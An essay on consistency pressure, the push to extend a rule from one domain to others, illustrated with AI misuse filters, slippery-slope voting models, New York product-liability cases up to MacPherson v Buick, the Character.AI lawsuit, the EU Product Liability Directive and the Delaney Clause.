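# Consistency pressure: how an AI safety rule in one domain leads to rules in riskier ones

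## What consistency pressure is and how it moves a rule

Suppose an AI company uses a classifier to stop its chatbot from answering questions about how to make biological weapons. A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. A journalist then asks why the chatbot still helps people who want to break into computer networks. Criminals attack networks every day, the journalist points out, whereas biological attacks are extremely rare, so the company seems to have guarded against the smaller problem and ignored the larger one. The company can hardly avoid choosing between adding a classifier for hacking, defending the difference and dropping the first classifier.

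Consistency pressure is the push to extend a rule from one area to another because covering only the first looks incoherent. It is far older than AI. Judges faced it when they decided which defective products a manufacturer is liable for, and legislators have faced it over food additives, banned images and age checks for websites. An extension is principled if someone has shown that the rule's reason holds in the new area, that the rule works there and that its drawbacks there are acceptable. Extending the rule without showing this is scope creep. The two are hard to tell apart when the decision is made, because advocates of either tend to begin by pointing out that the rule already applies in a similar area.

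### The a fortiori argument

People who press for an extension often rely on an a fortiori argument: a rule that applies to one case must apply to another in which the reason for the rule is stronger. The legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida (2017), in *Arguing a fortiori*, works out the form of such arguments from an everyday specimen about a friend's drinking habits. The friend does not touch cider, so he will certainly refuse whisky. The inference holds only if he refuses cider because of its alcohol content. If he objects to drinks made from fruit, whisky may suit him very well. Fitted to the chatbot, the full argument runs as follows:

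1. There is some level of danger at which a company ought to filter a topic, as long as nothing speaks against it.
2. Biological weapons reach that level.
3. Hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons.
4. Hacking therefore reaches that level too.
5. The company therefore ought to filter hacking, as long as nothing speaks against it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the last two. But Duarte d'Almeida observes that people who argue this way very often state only their claims about the familiar case and the new one, and leave their audience to supply the scale, the threshold and the ranking. These omissions make the argument hard to check, and he suggests they may also give it considerable rhetorical strength.

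The ranking in step 3 depends on what one measures. Hacking ranks above biological weapons by number of attacks, but below them by the number of people a single attack might kill. Any two things can be ranked in either order by some property, so the arguer has to name the scale that matters and defend it. In 1929 Lord Hewart, an English judge, dismissed an argument of this kind. A lawyer had claimed that regulations against motor cars obstructing the highway must apply all the more to vehicles too heavy to count as motor cars. Hewart replied that one might as well argue that a statute about dogs applies even more to horses. Duarte d'Almeida finds this dismissal hasty, because whether the argument works depends on the scale. The regulations were meant to prevent obstruction, and a bigger vehicle plausibly obstructs more.

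An older shipping case involved the opposite mistake. The dispute was over whether drums of petrol in the hold of the *Elmir Roberts*, a wooden vessel, had substantially increased the insurer's risk. Evidence at the trial suggested that whatever made petrol dangerous on an iron ship made it even more dangerous on a wooden one. On appeal, Lord Justice Younger disagreed. He reasoned that an iron ship might well survive a fire that never reached any petrol, so carrying petrol made a real difference to its risk. The *Elmir Roberts* carried her own fuel oil and 600 tons of wooden staves, and a serious fire would have destroyed her before reaching the drums. The petrol therefore added less to the danger, although she was the more dangerous ship. Safety rules should likewise be compared by how much difference they make, which may be very little in a very dangerous area.

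Even a sound a fortiori argument supports only equal treatment. In an English inheritance case reported in 1983, a widow's lawyer argued that a divorced wife in her position would have received £350,000, so a widow should, a fortiori, receive £450,000. Lord Justice Oliver rejected that step, and Duarte d'Almeida agrees with him because the argument could have shown only that the widow deserved as much as a divorced wife. She needed a separate argument for anything more. Likewise, a topic twice as dangerous as biological weapons would not need a filter twice as strict for that reason alone.

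The clause "as long as nothing speaks against it" is important in safety policy. Duarte d'Almeida includes a condition of this kind because a reason can be strong enough to reach the threshold and still be outweighed by a stronger reason against it. The most likely reasons against a safety rule are that it does little good or too much damage. Someone who moves from "hacking is more dangerous" to "filter hacking" therefore also assumes, usually without saying so, that the rule works as well in the new area as in the old one and does no more damage there.

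### A worked example

An invented example with round numbers shows how much depends on those two premises. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and harm and cost are measured in the same arbitrary units. The net gain from a rule is the expected harm multiplied by the share the rule prevents, minus the rule's cost.

| Invented figures | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
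| Expected harm without the rule | 100 | 300 |
| Share of the harm that the rule prevents | 50% | 5% |
| Harm prevented | 50 | 15 |
| Cost of the rule | 20 | 40 |
| Net gain | +30 | −25 |

Area B is three times as dangerous as area A, with 300 units of harm compared with 100, but that alone doesn't show whether the rule should be extended to it. In this example, the extension produces a net loss of 25. To break even, the rule would have to prevent 40 of the 300 units, or just over 13 per cent. If it prevented 20 per cent, the extension would produce a net gain of 20 and its advocates would be right.

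Totals can also mislead. With the rule in both areas, the overall gain is 5, so a reviewer who assessed the whole package would find it better than no rule and might approve it. But with the rule in area A alone, the gain is 30, so on these figures the inconsistent policy is better than either consistent one.

Such gaps are plausible. A rule may do little in a dangerous area because the danger has many sources and the rule blocks only one of them. It may also have greater downsides there because the knowledge it restricts is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. People who defend networks need to know how intruders get in, so a crude filter on hacking would produce many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Only evidence, not invented figures, can show whether real misuse filters fail for these reasons.

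In practice, nobody has such tidy numbers. A rule's downsides might include lost privacy, blocked research and legitimate users who give up, and people disagree about how to weigh these against a small chance of catastrophe. The formula is still a useful checklist for finding which quantities an argument from danger leaves out.

### Levelling up and levelling down

There are two ways to remove an inconsistency, and a complaint about it doesn't settle which to use. Levelling up means extending the rule to the uncovered case, and levelling down means relaxing it in the covered case. The journalist in the opening example wants a filter on hacking, but an opponent of all filters could make the same complaint and conclude that the company should drop its filter on biological weapons. In the invented example, levelling up loses 25 units and levelling down loses 30. Keeping the difference does better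 than either, but someone has to explain it.

In American constitutional law, consistency pressure can lead courts to extend a law or to strike it down. An underinclusive law leaves out activities that pose the same problem as those it covers, and in some fields, including free speech, courts may treat that as a defect. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives an example of each outcome in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). If a legislature bans picketing outside people's homes but exempts labour disputes, a court will probably strike down the entire ban. If a legislature gives parents vouchers for private secular schools only, a court might conclude that religious schools must be included too. When people attack a gap in a safety rule, somebody else may likewise decide whether to close it by extending the rule or by removing it.

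### How a compromise can give way without anyone changing their mind

Volokh is more concerned with what voters and legislators do when no court compels them. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision that a person might find appealing materially raises the probability that others will bring about a second decision that the person opposes. The first decision need not logically require the second. Of the several mechanisms he describes, the equality slippery slope is closest to consistency pressure. In it, a partial measure wins support for a fuller one because some people dislike unequal treatment more than they dislike either extreme.

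Volokh's example is school vouchers. The state can offer no vouchers, vouchers for secular private schools only, or vouchers for all private schools, including religious ones. Volokh divides the voters into six groups by how they rank these options.

| Group | Share | Ranking, best to worst | Secular-only instead of none? | All instead of secular-only? | All instead of none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
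| 1 | 10% | none, secular-only, all | no | no | no |
| 2 | 20% | none, all, secular-only | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 20% | secular-only, none, all | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 10% | secular-only, all, none | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | 10% | all, none, secular-only | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | 30% | all, secular-only, none | yes | yes | yes |
| **In favour** | | | **60%** | **60%** | **50%** |

He also assumes that a change in the law needs about 55 per cent support, because a bill must typically pass two chambers and obtain an executive's signature, and because political systems favour the status quo. A direct proposal to fund all private schools attracts groups 4, 5 and 6, or 50 per cent, and fails. A proposal to fund only secular schools attracts groups 3, 4 and 6, or 60 per cent, and passes. Voters then choose between secular-only vouchers and vouchers for all schools, and groups 2, 5 and 6 supply 60 per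 cent for the wider scheme. A later attempt to abolish vouchers would attract only groups 1, 2 and 3, or 50 per cent, so the wider scheme would remain. By voting for secular-only vouchers, its first choice, group 3 helped bring about the outcome it likes least.

No voter's preferences change. The slide happens because group 2, which wanted no vouchers, considers excluding religious schools worse than giving vouchers to everyone. If those voters held group 1's preferences instead, the second proposal would get 40 per cent and the compromise would survive. Volokh calculates that where 54 per cent of voters already favour the full measure, the slide can occur with just 2 per cent in group 2 and 2 per cent in group 3.

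All these percentages are hypothetical, so they prove that such a slide is possible but not how often it happens. Volokh does point to apparent instances, including Dutch case law on assisted suicide. Dutch courts began by declining to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They then extended the principle to patients with unbearable suffering who were not terminally ill, to a patient in mental pain in a 1992 case, and in 1994 to a fifty-year-old woman whose pain came partly from the death of her two sons. The judges in the 1994 case held that what mattered was whether the suffering was irreversible, whatever its source. They found the doctor guilty of neglecting procedural safeguards but imposed no punishment. The reasoning from equality does not establish that a doctor can recognise irreversible suffering as reliably in a bereaved patient as in a dying one, even though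 the courts may have been following a sound reason at each step. Premises of this sort also tend to go unstated in a fortiori arguments.

Promises to stop at the first step may not hold for long. Volokh's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, published on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, compares two newspaper reports. In 1993 the vice chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that there was any "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission's concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. By 2000 the commission had banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. This sequence does not show that the earlier measure led to the ban, as opinion about smoking may have shifted for other reasons.

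Volokh advises people in group 3's position to ask, before they vote for a compromise, what share of the full measure's current opponents would switch sides once the compromise was law. They might also write the limit into the compromise itself. For instance, people who support red-light cameras but oppose fining a car's owner for another driver's offence could insist on a clause that forbids such fines. The clause would not bind a later legislature, but Volokh thinks it might carry some moral or political weight.

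In free speech disputes, the resentment behind an equality slippery slope is called "censorship envy". When the law makes an exception to free speech for one group, others may resent having no exception for their own cause. Defenders of campus speech codes, for example, have argued that the law already restricts defamation and false advertising to suit powerful interests, and that a Black student who suffers racist abuse has at least as strong a claim to protection. Volokh concedes that one might equally call this attitude a worthy love of consistency. In 2000 the mayor of Indianapolis defended limits on children's access to violent arcade games as "a natural extension of current restrictions communities have on pornography". A federal trial judge accepted the comparison, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2001, which shows that institutions can resist this pressure.

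For the voting model to apply to an AI company's filters, there must be a group 2 of people who would prefer no filters but would rather have filters on both biological weapons and hacking than on biological weapons alone. Such people may be rare, because someone who dislikes filters will usually prefer one filter to two. Consistency pressure can work without them. Advocates who wanted both filters from the start can appeal to equality to try to persuade others, as Volokh suspects some people who call for new speech restrictions do. People's preferences may also change, and psychological experiments have examined whether people widen their idea of what counts as harmful.

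### Which cases count as alike

Whether a gap looks arbitrary depends on which cases people regard as similar. Lawyers have long reasoned from one case to the next in this way, and Edward Levi's classic account, according to Harvard's *How Reasoning By Analogy Works in Law*, follows the process through disputes over inherently dangerous objects. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, breaks it into five steps:

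1. A first case has certain features.
2. A second case shares some of those features and may have others of its own.
3. The law treats the first case in a certain way.
4. Some principle explains why the law does so.
5. Because the same principle covers the second case, the law should treat that case in the same way.

Sunstein regards the search for the principle as the crucial step and the most difficult one.

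Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so resemblance alone doesn't settle which rule should apply. Questions about biological weapons and questions about hacking are both requests for technical help that could injure strangers. If a company blocks questions about biological weapons for that reason, it should also block questions about hacking, along with many about chemistry and locksmithing. Suppose instead that the company blocks questions about biological weapons because one success could kill thousands of people and almost no honest user needs the answer. Most questions about hacking then fall outside the principle. The filter is the same under both explanations, so an outsider can't tell from the filter alone which reason the company had.

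The company may not know either. Sunstein notes that people often handle the search for a principle through incompletely theorised agreements, in which they agree on an outcome but not on the deeper reasons for it. This is a sensible way to get a first rule adopted, but it causes problems when the company considers a second. One employee may support the filter on biological weapons because of the possible deaths and another because of the legal exposure, and they may not discover that their reasons differ until hacking comes up.

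Scholars disagree about how serious this weakness is. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) argues that a lawyer's perception of similarity rests on knowledge, experience and training, and is therefore more than an arbitrary hunch. This is less reassuring for AI capabilities that are a few months old than for fields where experts have seen many cases and learned how they turned out. *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law* (Sherwin, 1999) argues that analogy is valuable partly because it keeps legal change gradual, and that this advantage does not depend on the rational force of the analogies. But small changes can still add up to a large one, and if the analogies have little rational force, each extension needs some other justification.

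Volokh doubts that careful drafting can contain the problem. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, he imagines a court that permits a ban on racist, sexist and anti-religious slurs. The judges can always justify the ban narrowly, for instance by saying that only bigoted epithets are low-value speech, which would leave other insults protected. But later judges may find that distinction unconvincing and extend the exception to all epithets, even though no precedent requires it. Volokh thinks judges may be especially prone to this because they must give principled reasons for the lines they draw. Companies and regulators that publish reasons for their safety rules probably face similar pressure to extend them, though keeping the reasons secret would hardly be better.

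People in AI policy compare AI to an unusually wide range of things. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), collects 55 of these analogies, including AI as a brain, a tool, a weapon, a product and the new electricity. It distinguishes five ways analogies affect the governance of a technology: they influence which innovations people pursue, how scholars study the technology's effects, which of those effects reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame the issue, and how legislatures and courts respond. Analogies matter for consistency pressure because each one brings in a different set of existing rules, which makes different gaps in the rules for AI apparent. People who think of AI as a product will ask why product safety law doesn't cover it, and those who compare it to nuclear weapons will worry about proliferation between states.

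Maas's account of the debate over releasing AI models shows how a comparison can bring in an unstated assumption. Some people treat AI as an open science, in which researchers should share new findings whatever the risks. Others compare it to cybersecurity, where publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders repair it. Maas doubts that either comparison captures the balance between attack and defence in AI. A society may find it much harder, or even impossible, to "patch" the social vulnerabilities that an AI system exploits. A disclosure norm that works for software could therefore fail for AI models, even if the two look similar.

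Framing can influence people's policy preferences without fully determining them. Maas cites a 2011 study in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures. Law-and-order responses were still the majority in the "virus" group, though a smaller one. His review for LawAI accordingly recommends that policymakers examine analogies rather than give them up, by checking which features each one highlights or hides, what other analogies they could have chosen, and what each would mean for regulation.

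### Four questions for the cases

Four questions help to separate a principled extension from scope creep:

1. Does the first rule's reason hold here?
2. Does the rule work here?
3. What does it cost here?
4. Was the first rule right?

None of the writers above proposes these questions as a set; this reference combines them to organise the cases. The question about the rule's reason corresponds to Sunstein's search for a principle. Answering it means stating why the original rule exists before claiming that the new area resembles the old one. The questions about effect and cost make explicit the two unstated premises of the a fortiori argument. Answering them takes evidence from the new area, because success in the old one may not carry over.

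The question about the original rule is the easiest to forget. Duarte d'Almeida points out that courts often take the claim about the familiar case from an earlier decision, even where they might have judged that case differently. This spares them from saying where the threshold lies. A regulator who extends an existing safety rule has the same convenience but risks copying a mistake into a larger area. If the original rule prevents little harm or costs too much, consistency is a reason to relax it, and relaxing it may be better justified than extending it.

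## Manufacturers' liability, from mislabelled poison to cars and chatbots

For much of the nineteenth century, English and American courts held that a careless manufacturer was liable only to the person who had bought the product from him. In 1852 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, made an exception for a mislabelled poison. For the next 64 years it decided which other products were enough like poison to fall under the exception, until a 1916 case about a car led it to state a general reason. American judges now face a similar question about chatbots.

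### The coach and the poison

Lawyers usually trace the old rule to the English Court of Exchequer's decision in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach, and other contractors supplied the horses and hired a driver, Winterbottom. The coach broke down because of hidden defects, and Winterbottom was seriously injured. The court held that he could not sue Wright, whose contract was with the Postmaster-General alone. Lawyers call this requirement of a direct contract "privity". Two judges defended the rule by pointing to what might follow from an exception. Lord Abinger warned that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by, with "the most absurd and outrageous consequences". Baron Alderson argued that if a court went one step beyond the contracting parties, it would have no reason not to go fifty.

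The New York case, *Thomas v. Winchester*, came ten years later. *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law*, a textbook chapter from the legal education publisher CALI, reprints much of the opinion. Mary Ann Thomas's husband bought her a jar labelled as extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine, but it held belladonna, a deadly poison that looks, smells and tastes much the same. She suffered spasms and "derangement of mind" before recovering. The business of a dealer named Winchester had put the false label on the jar, which then passed through two druggists before it reached her. The court still allowed her to recover damages from Winchester.

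Chief Judge Ruggles kept the old rule for ordinary goods, under which someone who hires a carelessly built wagon from its second owner can't sue the builder when it overturns. He gave several reasons for treating the poison differently. The false label put human life in "imminent danger". Had Mrs Thomas died, Winchester's employee would have been guilty of manslaughter. And because Winchester sold to a dealer, who was unlikely to take the medicine himself, the danger fell mostly on some later buyer. Judge Gardiner agreed with the result only because a statute made it a crime to sell belladonna without a poison label. The judges therefore agreed on the result but not the reasons, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. This left later judges some freedom to choose which reason justified the exception.

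### Wheel, boiler, scaffold and urn

In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), the court refused to extend the exception, in an opinion by Judge Hunt. A manufacturer had sold a balance wheel for a circular saw after pointing out its defects to the buyer. The wheel ran for five years before a neighbour took it over, and then it flew apart and killed him. His representatives argued that the wheel, like the poison, was a dangerous instrument. Hunt replied that poison, gunpowder, spring guns and loaded rifles are by their nature "calculated to do injury to mankind", whereas an iron wheel belongs with wagon axles and "the common chair in which we sit". He added that every use of the poison sold as dandelion would do harm, while the wheel had run safely for five years.

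Three years later the same court decided *Losee v. Clute*, a case about a boiler. The evidence suggested that its makers had used poor iron and knew it would stand near houses and shops, where an explosion would probably kill people. It blew up after about three months and damaged a neighbour's property. Lott, who wrote the opinion, thought all responsibility had passed to the company that bought the boiler, because that company had tested, accepted and run it. The poison case seemed to offer a strong argument for liability, since a boiler like that seems at least as dangerous as a jar of belladonna. Lott dismissed the argument in one sentence, saying Hunt's opinion on the balance wheel showed that the poison case did not apply. But Hunt had relied on five years of safe use and a defect disclosed to the buyer, while the boiler had lasted only three months and Lott mentioned no such disclosure.

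The court accepted the comparison with poison in Judge Rapallo's opinion in *Devlin v. Smith* (1882). A builder named Stevenson had put up a ninety-foot scaffold so that a painter's workmen could paint the dome of a county courthouse. Part of it gave way and a workman fell to his death. A witness testified that Stevenson should have lashed the joint with rope instead of nailing it. Rapallo repeated the old rule but held that the scaffold came within the exception, because any serious defect would naturally throw men from a great height and Stevenson had built it for the painter's workmen to stand on. In an earlier case, *Coughtry v. Globe Woolen Co.*, the court had already found such a duty over a scaffold more than fifty feet high. That scaffold stood on the defendant's own premises, but Rapallo thought the duty could exist even where the scaffold did not. He ordered a new trial of the claim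 against Stevenson. The scaffold resembled the poison because careless work on it would probably kill someone other than the customer, though it could hardly have met Hunt's description of a dangerous instrument, since it was not built to hurt people.

In *Torgesen v. Schultz* (1908), the court considered the case of a domestic servant who had lost an eye when a siphon of soda water exploded after she stood it against ice on a very hot day. A physics instructor from Columbia University tested 71 of the company's siphons under similar conditions, and five exploded, all within half a minute. Judge Willard Bartlett also drew on the company's circular, which advertised its precautions against accidents. He reasoned that the company would have had no need to mention these precautions unless accidents were likely without them. He sent the question of negligence to a jury.

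The coffee urn case, *Statler v. George A. Ray Manufacturing Co*, followed a year later. The urn, which used steam to heat water for a hotel, burst almost the first time it was used, scalding two people and killing a third. A lower court, the New York Appellate Division (1908), had remarked that a steam boiler comes "very near belonging to the list" of poison, gunpowder and loaded rifles. On appeal, Judge Hiscock (1909) regarded it as settled that the maker of such an appliance could be liable to strangers. He did not mention the earlier boiler case, which had gone the other way. The court still set aside the hotel president's award and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had admitted improper evidence, including the cost of the president's $1,500 trip to the south for his health.

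### Cardozo's reason

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in 1910. While he was driving it, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the crash injured him. Another company had made the wheel, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection by Buick would have revealed the defect. Buick argued that the exception covered only poisons, explosives and other things that normally injure or destroy. Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, answered with the scaffold and the coffee urn, which are dangerous only if someone makes them badly. He then set out when a manufacturer owes a duty of care to people other than its buyer:

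1. The product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if the manufacturer makes it negligently.
2. The manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it.
3. The manufacturer knows that they will use it without testing it again.

The car met all three conditions. Buick had designed it to go fifty miles an hour, it had seats for three, and the buyer was a dealer who meant to resell it. As Cardozo observed, Buick's reading of the law would have protected the dealer, who was almost the only person certain not to use the car.

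The court could also explain some of its earlier refusals now that it had a reason instead of a list. The balance wheel had lasted five years, so the danger could hardly have been imminent, and the boiler's buyer had tested it. The reason also had limits. Danger had to be probable, since almost anything can be dangerous if it is defective, and Cardozo left open whether makers of component parts owed a similar duty.

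The only dissent came from Willard Bartlett, by then chief judge, who had written the soda siphon opinion. He argued that the car had been moving at eight miles an hour, and that a bad wheel at that speed was no more dangerous than one on a horse-drawn carriage, whose maker owed strangers no duty. Here consistency pressure worked against extending liability. But extending the duty to carriage makers would also have removed the inconsistency, and Cardozo's test might well cover them. Bartlett also noted that the wheel's maker had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none previously found defective. That record has little bearing on whether Buick owed a duty, because Cardozo's test depended on how dangerous a badly made wheel would be, and a rare defect can be as deadly as a common one. It matters more to how much inspection was reasonable. Bartlett concluded that if the law had become archaic,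 the legislature should change it.

### Levi's moving rule

Edward Levi, a University of Chicago law professor who later became US attorney general, used these cases as an extended example in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). He described reasoning from case to case as a three-step process. A judge sees a similarity between an earlier case and the new one, states the rule implicit in the earlier case, and applies that rule to the new case. Since the judge notices the similarity before stating the rule, the wording of the rule already reflects the new case. Levi concluded that rules change as they are applied.

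He also described three stages in the life of a legal concept. First, courts compare cases and search for a phrase that captures what the cases have in common. The phrase then becomes more or less fixed, and courts decide whether new cases fit it. Finally the concept breaks down, because courts have extended the law so far by comparing cases that the phrase no longer helps. "Inherently dangerous" fits this pattern fairly well. Judges argued for decades over which objects the phrase described, and in 1916 Cardozo dismissed the distinction between inherent and imminent danger as "verbal niceties".

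The judges' own statements of the exception offer a way to test Levi's claim about change.

| Year and object | What the exception covered, as the court put it | Would a car qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852, poison | Negligence that puts human life in imminent danger | Unclear; a wagon would not |
| 1870, balance wheel | Things that by nature injure people and are generally meant to | No |
| 1882, scaffold | Things that a defect makes imminently dangerous, with serious injury a natural and probable result | Probably |
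| 1909, coffee urn | Inherently dangerous things that negligent construction makes imminently dangerous | Arguable |
| 1916, car | Things reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if negligently made, which others will use untested | Yes |

The wording did change, as Levi claimed, but it narrowed in 1870 before it widened. Hunt's version was hard to reconcile even with the original case, since Winchester's jar was sold as medicine. *The Myths of MacPherson* (Zipursky and Goldberg, 2016) makes this point and argues that the 1916 decision changed much less than its fame suggests. On this reading, the court had abandoned Hunt's version by 1882, and both of its relevant decisions in the ten years before 1916 had rejected privity as a bar to liability, so Cardozo was following precedent when he ruled against Buick.

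That defence covers only the last step, so the earlier ones still need to be justified. Cardozo conceded that the scaffold and urn cases might have extended the original rule, but added that if so, "this court is committed to the extension". Levi's claim is most convincing when applied to the whole period. A lawyer who had read only the 1852 opinion, in which a careless wagon builder owed strangers nothing, would probably have advised a carmaker that it owed them nothing either.

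### Can such reasoning justify any result?

If judges can choose which similarity matters and then word the rule to fit, they can apparently reach any result they like. The New York cases give this objection some support. Courts held that steam boilers fell outside the exception in 1873 but inside it in 1909. In 1915, a year before the Buick decision, a federal appeals court ruled for Cadillac in a claim over another defective car wheel, though it had many of the same precedents before it.

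Levi accepted that this kind of reasoning treats somewhat different things as equal under rules that judges work out as they go, but he replied that a court hears both sides. Each party offers the comparison that favours it, so the judge must choose openly between rival analogies, and later courts can revisit the choice. This procedure worked well in the Buick case, where Buick offered poisons and explosives as comparisons, MacPherson's side could point to the scaffold, and Bartlett put the argument for the carriage comparison in print for later lawyers to use. It worked badly in the boiler case because Lott never explained why a balance wheel was the right comparison.

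Open argument also can't supply missing facts. In a 1903 opinion that Bartlett admired, the federal judge Walter Sanborn said that a car's manufacturer could not ordinarily foresee injury to anyone but its owner. Cardozo thought such injury "almost inevitable", and said that he and Sanborn disagreed about how to apply a principle they shared. Records of how often bad wheels injured passengers might have helped to settle this, but neither Cardozo's opinion nor Bartlett's cites any. The physicist's 71 siphons are the closest thing to a measurement in this line of cases.

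Cardozo also did not estimate what the wider duty would cost manufacturers or how many injuries it would prevent. Several scholars, including Grant Gilmore and Richard Posner, have read his opinion as a policy decision disguised as an exercise in precedent. Zipursky and Goldberg reject this reading because nothing in his other writings or his letters suggests such a disguise. Either way, the opinion gives readers no calculation to check. The court showed carefully that the reason for the poison exception also applied to cars, but it largely assumed that the duty would work there at an acceptable cost. The extension was therefore better argued than most, but incomplete.

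### How far the new rule went

Courts adopted the new reason slowly. Jeffrey Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, argues that New York's own intermediate appeals courts slowed its progress, and describes resistance in Massachusetts and Mississippi. Even the Court of Appeals applied it inconsistently. In 1927 it overturned a verdict for a fourteen-month-old girl injured by glass in a bottle of milk, because her mother, rather than the girl, had bought the milk. CALI notes that the judges, Cardozo among them, simply cited a 1923 decision against a woman who had bitten on a nail in a cake bought by her employer.

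Other judges thought the rule was being extended too far. In 1936 the court held a manufacturer liable for a coffee pot's broken handle in *Hoenig v. Central Stamping Company*. Chief Judge Crane dissented, objecting that the makers of every coffee pot and dishpan would now have to pay for broken handles. "There must be a limit somewhere," he wrote, proposing that liability depend on the probability of danger. Cardozo had set the same limit, so Crane could use the reason behind the rule to argue against extending it. Lord Abinger had no such reason to draw on, so he could only limit liability to the parties to the contract.

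A larger change came in 1963, when the Supreme Court of California made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if nobody proved carelessness, a rule known as strict liability. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries instead of people who could not protect themselves. Zipursky and Goldberg dispute the account in many textbooks that strict liability continued the Buick case. They call it a myth because Cardozo upheld a jury's finding that Buick had been careless. If they are right, strict liability needed its own justification. Where strict liability applies, an injured person must often first show that the thing that caused the harm counts as a product.

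### Is a chatbot app a product?

Megan Garcia faced that hurdle when she sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer, began using the app shortly after he turned fourteen in April 2023 and later died by suicide. Her complaint alleged that the company designed the app to manipulate users with a program that "misrepresents itself as a real person", Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The company argued, among other things, that strict liability did not apply because the app was software, not a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

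On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, rejected that argument. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In her view, only the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that she let several claims proceed, including one for wrongful death, and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. As The Dispatch explained, a judge at this stage assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks only whether the plaintiff could win. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

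Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) traces the Florida ruling's reasoning to litigation over social media addiction, in which the platforms had argued that they were services and not products. The guide takes the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending an approach based on function and design to AI systems, but one trial judge's preliminary decision is limited support for that claim. The law professor Eric Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or else that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", a fear similar to Lord Abinger's.

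The analogy with social media is weakest when a court has to separate design from expression. On a social network, the company designs the feed and other people write most of the posts, so a court can examine the feed without judging the posts. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. If a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it is a real person, the statement could be classed as either a design defect or expression. Missing age checks or a missing alarm for suicidal messages would be easier to class as design. The Florida case will not resolve how to class such statements, because the parties settled in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered the question. The ruling binds no other court, though it may persuade some. Companies can also respond to such suits without waiting for a judgment, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT.

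### The European Union's answer by statute

The EU has left the extension to legislators, as Bartlett recommended in 1916. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lists software as a product, and the preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or over the internet. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it is due to apply to products placed on the market after that date. Its 1985 predecessor will continue to govern older products.

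As under the old directive, injured people don't have to prove carelessness, but they do have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. These could be very hard to prove against an AI system whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The new directive therefore allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound. It also counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. To avoid hampering research and innovation, it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. These provisions address whether the rule will work for software and what drawbacks it will have there. The New York judges had mostly left such questions unexamined.

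The directive nevertheless raises the same difficulty as Conway's ruling. Its preamble says that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. Courts in the member states will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the text of an e-book or the behaviour of a machine.

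## The American ban on cancer-causing food additives

The Delaney Clause bars the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose or the size of the risk. Congress adopted the clause in 1958, copied it into the law on colour additives in 1960 and added a modified version to the law on animal drugs in 1968. The New York judges who widened manufacturers' liability did so one product at a time and gave reasons each time, whereas Congress could extend a rule to a whole new field with a single vote. The FDA then had to apply the rule for decades while the science changed.

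### A clause added at the last minute

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, chaired a committee that investigated chemicals in food and reported in 1952. The film star Gloria Swanson took up his cause. At a lunch that year, she begged several hundred women at the Congressional Wives Club to make their husbands vote for his proposals.

The FDA's parent department at first opposed a special rule on cancer because its own bill already required proof that an additive was safe. It considered singling out one class of diseases "anomalous". According to a legislative history in the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the House committee published its report on the bill without the cancer clause on 28 July 1958, then added the clause before the debate on 13 August. By then the department had dropped its objection in return for wording that limited the evidence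 to "appropriate" tests. Supporters argued that medical science could not identify a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance. The one congressman who openly opposed the clause said it would be "impossible to administer".

The clause leaves many decisions to the FDA's scientists. In *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, the law professor Richard Merrill (1988) points out that they must decide, for instance, whether to count benign tumours and whether a result in one sex of one species is enough evidence. They must also decide whether a substance is a "food additive", since the legal definition excludes pesticides on raw crops and substances that the government approved before 1958. But once they conclude that an additive causes cancer, they can't approve it, however small they think the risk is.

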